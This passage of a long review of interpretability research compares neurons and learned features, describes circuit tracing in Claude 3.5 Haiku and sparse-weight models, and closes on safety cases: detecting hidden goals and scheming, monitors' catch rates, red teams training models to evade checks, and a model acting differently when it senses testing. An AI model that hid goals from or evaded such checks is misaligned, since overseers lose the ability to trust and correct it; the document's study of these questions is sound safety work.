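They also looked at how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

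| Group | Example of what a neuron in it responds to or promotes |
|---|---|
| Capital | The word "capital" in several languages |
| State | Statehood |
| Dallas | Places in Texas |
| Texas | Texas |
| Say a capital | "is" in a sentence about a state capital |
| Say Austin | Words ending in "un" |

Anthropic had found the same six groups in a different model using learned features. Scaling the neurons' activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. A single "say a capital" neuron was enough to change the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

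These interventions are good evidence that some neurons have the roles their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for being readable and left the other 234 out of their explanation.

### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and now thinks he and his colleagues misread the evidence about neurons. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which helped persuade the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

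One of the main examples Cammarata and his colleagues gave was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. He thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

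Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict.

Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he calls each sign a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

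These figures depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so whether it has one job depends on how weak an activation one counts. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

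That makes sense to someone who has watched the neuron develop, but without that history, "iy" and "do it yourself" would look like the kind of unrelated triggers that made researchers doubt neurons as a unit. If researchers can decide which uses are related after seeing them, nearly any mixture could pass. A convincing audit would set the rule for what counts as related beforehand, and would also apply it to random mixtures of neurons to see how many pass.

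*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also gives direct evidence against neurons, at least in older networks. It compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the 2012 image network AlexNet, and found that explanations using neurons were less complete and harder to interpret. This fits Cammarata's account of how architecture has changed, but it also means that the claim that neurons are "already clean" doesn't hold for neural networks in general.

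### Testing the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It set out three ways neurons could be a bad unit. They might rarely do anything identifiable on their own, they might respond to too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire. The paper tested all three possibilities in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router picks which small networks, or experts, run on a token, and one shared expert always runs.

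Each neuron in this model multiplies two numbers, both of which it computes from the layer's input:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. If the gate is 3 and the other number is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts 5.7 times its vector from the residual stream. If the gate is −3 instead, the activation is only about 0.3.

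On each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. The surviving neurons differ from token to token, so this means that few neurons matter at any one time, not that 92% of them are useless.

A 2.9% rise in loss could be more serious than it sounds. If the loss were 2.0 and 1.7 of that came from text that no model could predict, the ablation would add 0.058, about a fifth of the 0.3 that a better model could in principle remove. An average over ordinary text would also hide serious damage to an ability the model rarely uses. The test shows that few activations are important, but it doesn't show whether anyone can interpret them.

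The researchers then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped firings with the same function into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The others had only a few, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. Neurons had most of their effect when their activation was above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so the finding applies mainly to the most extreme 6% of activations. A rare mode may also matter a lot to someone looking for rare behaviour.

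**Predicting when a neuron fires.** AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only this description, a judge model distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because even a wrong description can pass it. For example, "American states" is the wrong description for the Colorado neuron, but it would still separate passages about Colorado from nearly all other text. Comparing against passages about Utah would be a better test because it would expose this error.

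An accuracy of 95% is also less informative when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, the judge produces about 50 false positives for every firing it correctly identifies.

In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues replaced the real activations with these predictions and measured how much of the damage from removing the neuron this undid. The predictions undid 73% of the maximum possible in this test, a figure that covers only strong activations. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible result was to undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing 0.0058, or 58% of the total. The figure is also for one neuron at a time. A circuit would need many simulated neurons to work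 together, and their errors could add up.

A model also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be hard to do with a completely wrong description. But a description that captured only one of a neuron's modes could pass this test, since the text needs to trigger only one.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

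Shone and Dunlap study what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what makes it fire. Their example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". (The tool is called John the Ripper.) An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

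In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which answers the objection that layers don't share a common code. The objection about facts partly stands, because making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

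The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it measures something different from the problem that made researchers give up on neurons. The "John" neuron has two meanings under the old definition but only one under the new definition, so some of the apparent progress since 2023 comes from the change in definition. The new definition is sensible for explaining what a neuron contributes but less useful for predicting when it will fire. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, uses both sides of the neuron for detection and auditing.

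### How many neurons does each token need?

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose about 20-fold (36 × 21.5 / 37.9). The other dense families also showed a rise:

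| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number needed grows much more slowly than the model does. The test is also slightly stricter for larger models, because they tend to have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. This might explain some of the growth, though probably not a 20-fold increase.

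The 92.2% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also looks less striking when the shared expert, which Goodfire left intact, is counted. In each layer, Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts chosen by the router. Including the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%, which implies that this expert has around 500 neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. By that measure, the model is still sparser than any of the Gemma 3 models at the ends of the range.

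Neurons in an expert may look selective partly because they see only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens instead. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

None of this shows that neurons are unreadable. inneratom-ai counted neurons but did not try to describe them. It plans a separate study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

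### A readable neuron is not an explained behaviour

Cammarata's essay drew praise as well as sharp criticism. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals, and thinks the essay makes the field look more advanced to the public than it is. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. He also thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

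These comments came before Goodfire's technical paper, which offers much more than a hunch. Potts's other point has held up better. A short description of each neuron would be real progress, but it would leave most of the work undone. Cammarata himself says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

His 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right because they refer to different things. The 90% is the share of units that have one main job. The 0.01%, presumably a guess, is about how much anyone understands of what the units do together. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, a single token would involve 286,000 neurons, and reading their descriptions at ten seconds each would take 33 days without a break.

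Reading every neuron's description still wouldn't reveal how the neurons interact. In the invented four-unit network, each unit has a short, accurate description, such as "both inputs are on", but none of these descriptions states the network's rule, that exactly one input must be on. Working out the rule also requires knowing how the units' contributions add up. In a language model, the neuron descriptions also leave out the attention heads.

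A description that explains a behaviour should predict something that isn't obvious from the prompt, a simple test proposed in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). It isn't very informative that a Texas neuron fires on a question about Dallas. The prompt alone gives no reason to expect that suppressing the Texas neurons would make the model name another state's capital, so that result is more informative.

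The choice of text also matters, because a description that works on ordinary documents may fail on the unusual inputs that people most want explained. testingthewaters suggests testing on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

### How to compare the two units fairly

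So far, most evidence for each unit comes from studies of that unit alone. The Transluce paper is the main exception, but it compared the size and faithfulness of circuits, not how well people could use them. It also points out that when Anthropic compared learned features with neurons, it chose the neurons by how active they were rather than by their effect on the output, which put the neurons at a disadvantage.

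A fairer experiment would give both units the same model, prompts, search method and ablation, and judge them by what their descriptions let someone predict. It could go like this:

1. Train transcoders for every MLP layer of a model such as Llama 3.1 8B. They are a better match for neurons than autoencoders are, because they also compute the layer's output from its input.
2. Use RelP to find a circuit of neurons and a circuit of transcoder features for the same task. Enlarge each until both reach the same faithfulness, without letting the feature circuit keep the transcoders' error.
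3. Describe both circuits within the same word limit, including their most important connections.
4. Give each description to a separate judge, and ask both judges to predict the model's answers to new prompts. These should include near misses, such as a question about Denver instead of Dallas, and inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.
5. Ask the judges to predict what happens when someone removes an attention head or a whole layer. Removing a neuron or a feature would favour one side.

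A third judge should see only the prompts, to show how much can be predicted without any circuit. A fourth should get descriptions of random directions in the model, since almost any fluent description may help a judge predict slightly better.

The word limit prevents neurons or features from doing better just because more of them are listed. If features did better, the next question would be whether the gain justified the compute used to train the transcoders. If neurons did worse only because there were too many of them to describe, it might be enough to group them, as Shafran and colleagues propose, without going back to a separate dictionary.

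## How much of a large model's behaviour have circuits explained?

Circuits have explained only a small part of what any large model does. In the most ambitious attempt, Anthropic's study of its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Explaining a whole behaviour, such as adding any two numbers, requires much more than explaining one prompt. Researchers have explained only a few simple behaviours this fully, and nobody has explained a whole language model.

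### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing* how to draw an attribution graph for one output token on one prompt. They developed the method on an 18-layer model before applying it to Haiku.

1. Build a replacement model. Train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each learned feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Put these features in place of the MLP neurons. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
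2. Freeze the attention patterns. Run the real model on the prompt and hold every attention pattern at the value it took, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. One feature's effect on another is now its activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the edges leading into it.
3. Add error nodes. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, insert the difference as a node of its own. Nothing leads into an error node, so the graph can't explain where its value came from.
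4. Prune the graph. Removing the nodes and edges with little influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.
5. Intervene. Change a group of features in the real model, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter because, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, separate transcoders for each layer tend to learn the same feature repeatedly.

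After step 3, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the real model only because the error nodes make up the difference. Without error nodes or frozen attention, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easy cases, where the model was more than 80% confident.

### Tracing the Dallas prompt

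Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the model both derives this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and recalls it from memory. In the paper's graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "say Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

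To test the two-step route, they set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

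The Sacramento result is the best evidence here because the graph predicted a specific new answer from the real model. Changes in other features are weaker evidence. The intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect before that layer agrees with the graph automatically. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

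### What the graphs leave out

The figure of a quarter is an informal estimate, and it doesn't mean that Lindsey and colleagues understand a quarter of what Haiku does. They say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The replacement score is one measure of what is missing. It is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from another error node. The score is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and errors account for the other 44% of the influence.

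In an example graph from the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61, so error nodes accounted for the other 39%. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the score was 0.37. Errors may matter more in Haiku, where the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% in the 18-layer model. Pruning a graph to make it readable causes further loss. On another prompt, pruning from 236 nodes to 27 lowered completeness, a more lenient score, from 0.87 to 0.58.

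On some prompts, the part the graph misses is what explains the answer. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally", which is ordinary induction. The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but, because attention is frozen, not to the repeated "Aunt" that makes the model attend there. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph showed the model copying the letter B, but not how it identified B as the correct answer.

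Tracing fails on other prompts for different reasons. When someone asked for malware in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. Graphs also show only active features, although a suppressed feature can matter just as much. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names suppress. The researchers found this by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin".

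Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. When they changed activations in both the real model and the replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore reasonably reliable for short steps but much less so for long chains.

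### How long a graph takes to read

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, but follow-up tests take additional time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that understanding the circuits takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

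Each graph covers one output token. At an hour and a half per graph, a 500-token answer would take 750 hours, or about 19 working weeks. Neighbouring graphs probably have a lot in common, which would save time, but longer prompts produce bigger graphs.

People reading a circuit can also misinterpret its features. Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5". They then plotted its activity on every two-digit addition, a complete check that few behaviours allow, and found that it detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

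Automation could reduce the work, but none of the automatic methods Ameisen and colleagues tried for grouping features was good enough. Birardi and Paulo (2025) have since worked on automatically interpreting attribution graphs in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) addresses the same problem for circuits.

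### Rebuilding the method on open models

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode compared their experience in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), introduced by Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath. They had reimplemented the method for GPT-2 and for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The graphs were generally sensible and reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, but they had gaps and some parts the researchers could not interpret. In many cases, the graphs contained too many error nodes for the researchers to trace the important circuits.

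By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia. This shows that the tool is easy to use, but generating a graph takes much less work than checking one.

Matching a model's output more closely doesn't guarantee a better explanation of the model. Fine-tuning GPT-2's transcoders to match its output reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also reduced the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

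In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to include attention in circuits by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features (*Transformer Circuits Thread*). Attention depends on matches between two tokens, so the explanation has to score pairs of features. With 235 active features per token, there are up to about 55,000 pairs for every two tokens, and each head weights them differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) consider this method progress but say it doesn't usually give simple circuits, because the computation is spread across many heads.

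### From one prompt to one behaviour

*The Circuits Research Landscape* calls attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Researchers have to compare many prompts to explain the general behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One path estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit, using features that act like entries in an addition table. For 36 + 59, suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were now adding 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, when by the same reasoning (6 + 6) it should have given 92, so the account is only partly right.

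Researchers disagree about how language models add numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that attribution graphs don't recover this structure, and suggests that transcoders "shatter" it into separate entries in a lookup table. The two accounts may describe the same computation, but someone who saw only the graphs would miss the pattern that connects the entries.

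*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) began with a narrower behaviour, writing a sentence of a requested length. The researchers found a subcircuit that counts down the remaining length, then looked for it elsewhere and found that the model relies on it in many tasks. The subcircuit represents length and position with the same geometry as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Starting from one task and then looking for others that use the same parts seems a more promising way to build a general picture than collecting graphs of single prompts.

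### Training models to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to have simple circuits from the start. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value over the training data. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

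One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

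The circuit for closing nested lists gave a better test of understanding. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole context. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the signal from a long nested list should resemble that from a flat one. The researchers correctly predicted that the full model would then output one closing bracket instead of two, a weakness few people would have guessed from the prompts alone. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

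Sparse models, however, take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Widening the model improves both, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day per circuit. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

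*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) comes closer to covering a whole model, because it tests weights across all the training data instead of on one task. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But explaining weights one at a time, like explaining neurons one at a time, doesn't yet show how they work together.

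### Connecting sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues propose "bridges" to apply their method to existing models. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one. Before each attention and MLP layer, one translator converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. The training objective is for a run that switches from one model to the other to still produce the dense model's output.

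Researchers can then change a readable part of the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. In one test, changing the sparse model's signal for quote type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, so the idea is still at an early stage.

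*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication posted on LessWrong, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also found that the researchers' method for finding circuits sometimes picks out ones that the full model can't have been using. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". Every sentence used to find the circuit named one man and one woman, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by reversing the second's. On sentences with two men or two women, where reversing fails, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

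The search even found a 30-node circuit for a nonsense task, outputting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The author set the removed nodes to zero, and thinks that using their average values, as OpenAI did, might have given larger but more faithful circuits. The 16-fold reduction may therefore depend partly on a lenient test. The bracket prediction is more reliable because the researchers confirmed it on the full model.

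### Should researchers still try to explain whole models?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* assumes that the work should be useful within about ten years and that researchers easily fool themselves without objective feedback. It therefore recommends that each project have a "proxy task", a measurable stand-in for its real goal, and that researchers try the simplest methods first.

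The team mostly cites how little the ambitious approach has delivered. Learned features still leave large errors, backup components make ablation experiments harder to interpret, and today's models work through long chains of reasoning and tool use that circuit methods can't yet handle. The team sees no sign that models built to be readable will become cheap enough for frontier use. It also spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and expected classifiers built on their features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but for the most part they didn't.

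Its main example of success is a simple intervention by Anthropic. The researchers subtracted one direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, which made the model act less as if it knew it was being tested. They did this without a detailed account of the underlying circuit.

Leo Gao defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He argues that behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming. He also argues that future AI will probably differ from today's, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. He denies that the ambitious approach lacks feedback, since researchers can measure how faithful a circuit is. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement.

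Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which consists of 26 whole attention heads. He says the sparse circuits explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The comparison favours the sparse circuits, because his team built its models to be readable, whereas GPT-2 small is an ordinary model. Gao acknowledges this difference but expects the techniques to extend to existing models. His next goal is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

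The two sides agree on more than you would expect from their titles. DeepMind's team calls ambitious interpretability work one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop, while Gao and colleagues say their method can't fully interpret a frontier model. The long-list trick is an adversarial example, and DeepMind's team accepts adversarial examples as a test of understanding.

They differ mainly on whether studying small models will help explain large ones. Gao hopes that the same patterns will recur as models grow. There is some evidence that general methods transfer to larger models, but much less that specific circuits do.

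A reply to Gao's post questions whether full understanding is a coherent goal. The writer argues that to be certain of any answer about a model, a person would have to understand the whole model, to rule out hidden structure that could overturn the answer. The writer then asks what still separates the ambitious approach from the pragmatic one if good but incomplete evidence is enough.

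## What would a circuit have to show to support a safety claim?

The evidence a circuit must provide depends on the safety claim. To explain a single incident, the circuit has to be the mechanism the model used on that occasion. To show that a model has no harmful mechanisms, researchers would have to account for the whole model on every possible input, and existing circuits fall far short of that.

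Developers make safety claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. A circuit always leaves something out, so developers can only use it in a safety case as a simplification. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should look for the simplifications in their argument and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. A circuit that recovers 90% of a model's performance may be true enough for deciding where to look for a bug, but not for letting the model work unsupervised.

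### Four kinds of claim

Each claim below needs a faithful circuit or signal, evidence that covers enough of the model and its inputs, and findings that transfer to the cases the claim is about.

| Claim | Faithfulness | Coverage | Transfer | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This mechanism caused this incident | The model used this mechanism, not a backup that gives the same output | The cause doesn't lie in a part the analysis left out | A rerun reproduces the incident | Faithfulness |
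| This mechanism will act the same way on new inputs | The intermediate steps are right, as well as the output | The tests include the kinds of input that might change the mechanism | The mechanism survives new wording and further training | Transfer |
| This monitor catches most cases | The signal accompanies the harmful behaviour, whether or not it causes it | The tests include most forms of the behaviour | The catch rate holds for real cases | Transfer |
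| No harmful mechanism exists | The description of every relevant part is right | The analysis covers the whole model and every input | The result holds in every situation the model will meet | Coverage |

The first claim is the easiest to test because researchers have the prompt and can change the suspected mechanism to see whether the incident still happens, much as Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas features for California ones and got "Sacramento". If the incident stops, the mechanism mattered. If it continues, the mechanism could still have been the original cause, because a backup may have taken over.

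The second claim needs evidence from unfamiliar inputs, because Wu, Tonin and Cevher showed that a circuit found on one prompt can fail on another. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that regulators could use simulatability tests, which check whether developers can predict a system's behaviour in new situations. The sparse-model circuit that correctly predicted errors on long nested lists would pass such a test, but only for one behaviour in a small model.

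A monitor requires the least understanding because it can rely on a signal that merely accompanies the behaviour. But then it may be unclear when one will occur without the other.

### Why absence is hardest to establish

A circuit search starts from a chosen behaviour, so a search for a deception circuit covers only the kinds of deception that the researchers thought of. A claim that the model contains no harmful mechanism must also cover behaviours they didn't think of, inputs they didn't try and parts of the model they haven't explained.

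Those unexplained parts can be large. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, error nodes accounted for 39% of the influence on the output. Even a very small gap could matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, so explaining 99.9% of them would leave 30,000 unexplained, more than enough to contain a harmful mechanism.

Enumerative safety is the hope that interpretability could justify a claim that a model is safe on any input, including unfamiliar ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes interpretability as "very far" from providing the confidence that a safety case based on understanding would need.

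*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), by Roger Grosse of Anthropic, outlines what a safety case might look like at ASL-4, one of the company's risk levels. Developers would use learned features to look for highly concerning signs, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these features fired more than a handful of times in deployment, the company would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

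Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how anyone would find these features. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that are active in its training data, and the features in question should almost never be active in normal use. Researchers could look for them in the model before its safety training, in transcripts of harmful behaviour from another source, or in a model that they prompt or perturb to misbehave. Each option assumes that the same features would be active if the deployed model misbehaved by itself. A reply on behalf of the sketch's authors suggests that circuits might work where single features fail, but adds that the logic would be similar, so the circuits would also have to transfer to misbehaviour in the deployed model.

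Grosse says that none of the sketches fully succeeds. Balesni, Meinke and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* about their own proposed safety arguments for AI systems that might covertly pursue misaligned goals. Their arguments rest on several assumptions, and researchers don't agree on what evidence would validate them.

### What a clean result is worth

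Suppose a model has a 2% chance of having a hidden goal, and a check raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one. Out of 10,000 such models, 200 would have a hidden goal and 9,800 would not.

| | Check catches 90% | Check catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a hidden goal that pass | 20 | 100 |
| Models without one that pass | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| Chance that a model that passes has a hidden goal | 0.2% | 1.1% |
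| Chance that a model that fails has a hidden goal | 27% | 17% |

A clean result lowers the probability from 2% to about 0.2% if the catch rate is 90%, but only to about 1.1% if the catch rate is 50%. Lowering it to 0.01% would require a catch rate of about 99.5%.

The catch rate is uncertain. Developers have no collection of models known to have developed hidden goals naturally, so they have to measure the rate on models with planted faults, often called model organisms. If a check finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The probability that a model has a hidden goal after a clean result could then be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.7%.

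Testing more models would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show that planted faults resemble natural ones. A fault added in a short round of extra training may be easier to isolate than a goal that developed alongside the model's useful abilities. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers can make realistic models of data poisoning, in which somebody plants bad behaviour through the training data, but that realistic scheming is much harder to produce. Researchers could study the first model they catch scheming, but waiting for one would be risky.

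Grosse's sketch makes the test harder by including a contest in which a red team trains a model to misbehave in a specific context while evading the checks, and a blue team tries to detect the misbehavior. This prevents developers from measuring the catch rate only on easy faults, but the result still depends on what the red team can build.

Tests with planted faults may also overstate how well some methods work more than others. Companies train their models heavily to sound friendly, while researchers put less effort into how their test models sound. A commenter on an essay by Neel Nanda suggests that asking a model about its goals may therefore work better in research than on a commercial model. Internal evidence might transfer better from test models to commercial ones, though it could have its own problems.

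### Nanda's case for an imperfect layer of defence

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) responds to an argument he used to accept. The argument is that interpretability looks like the way to get reliable assurance, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal computations seems harder. Nanda wrote the essay after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more work on interpretability.

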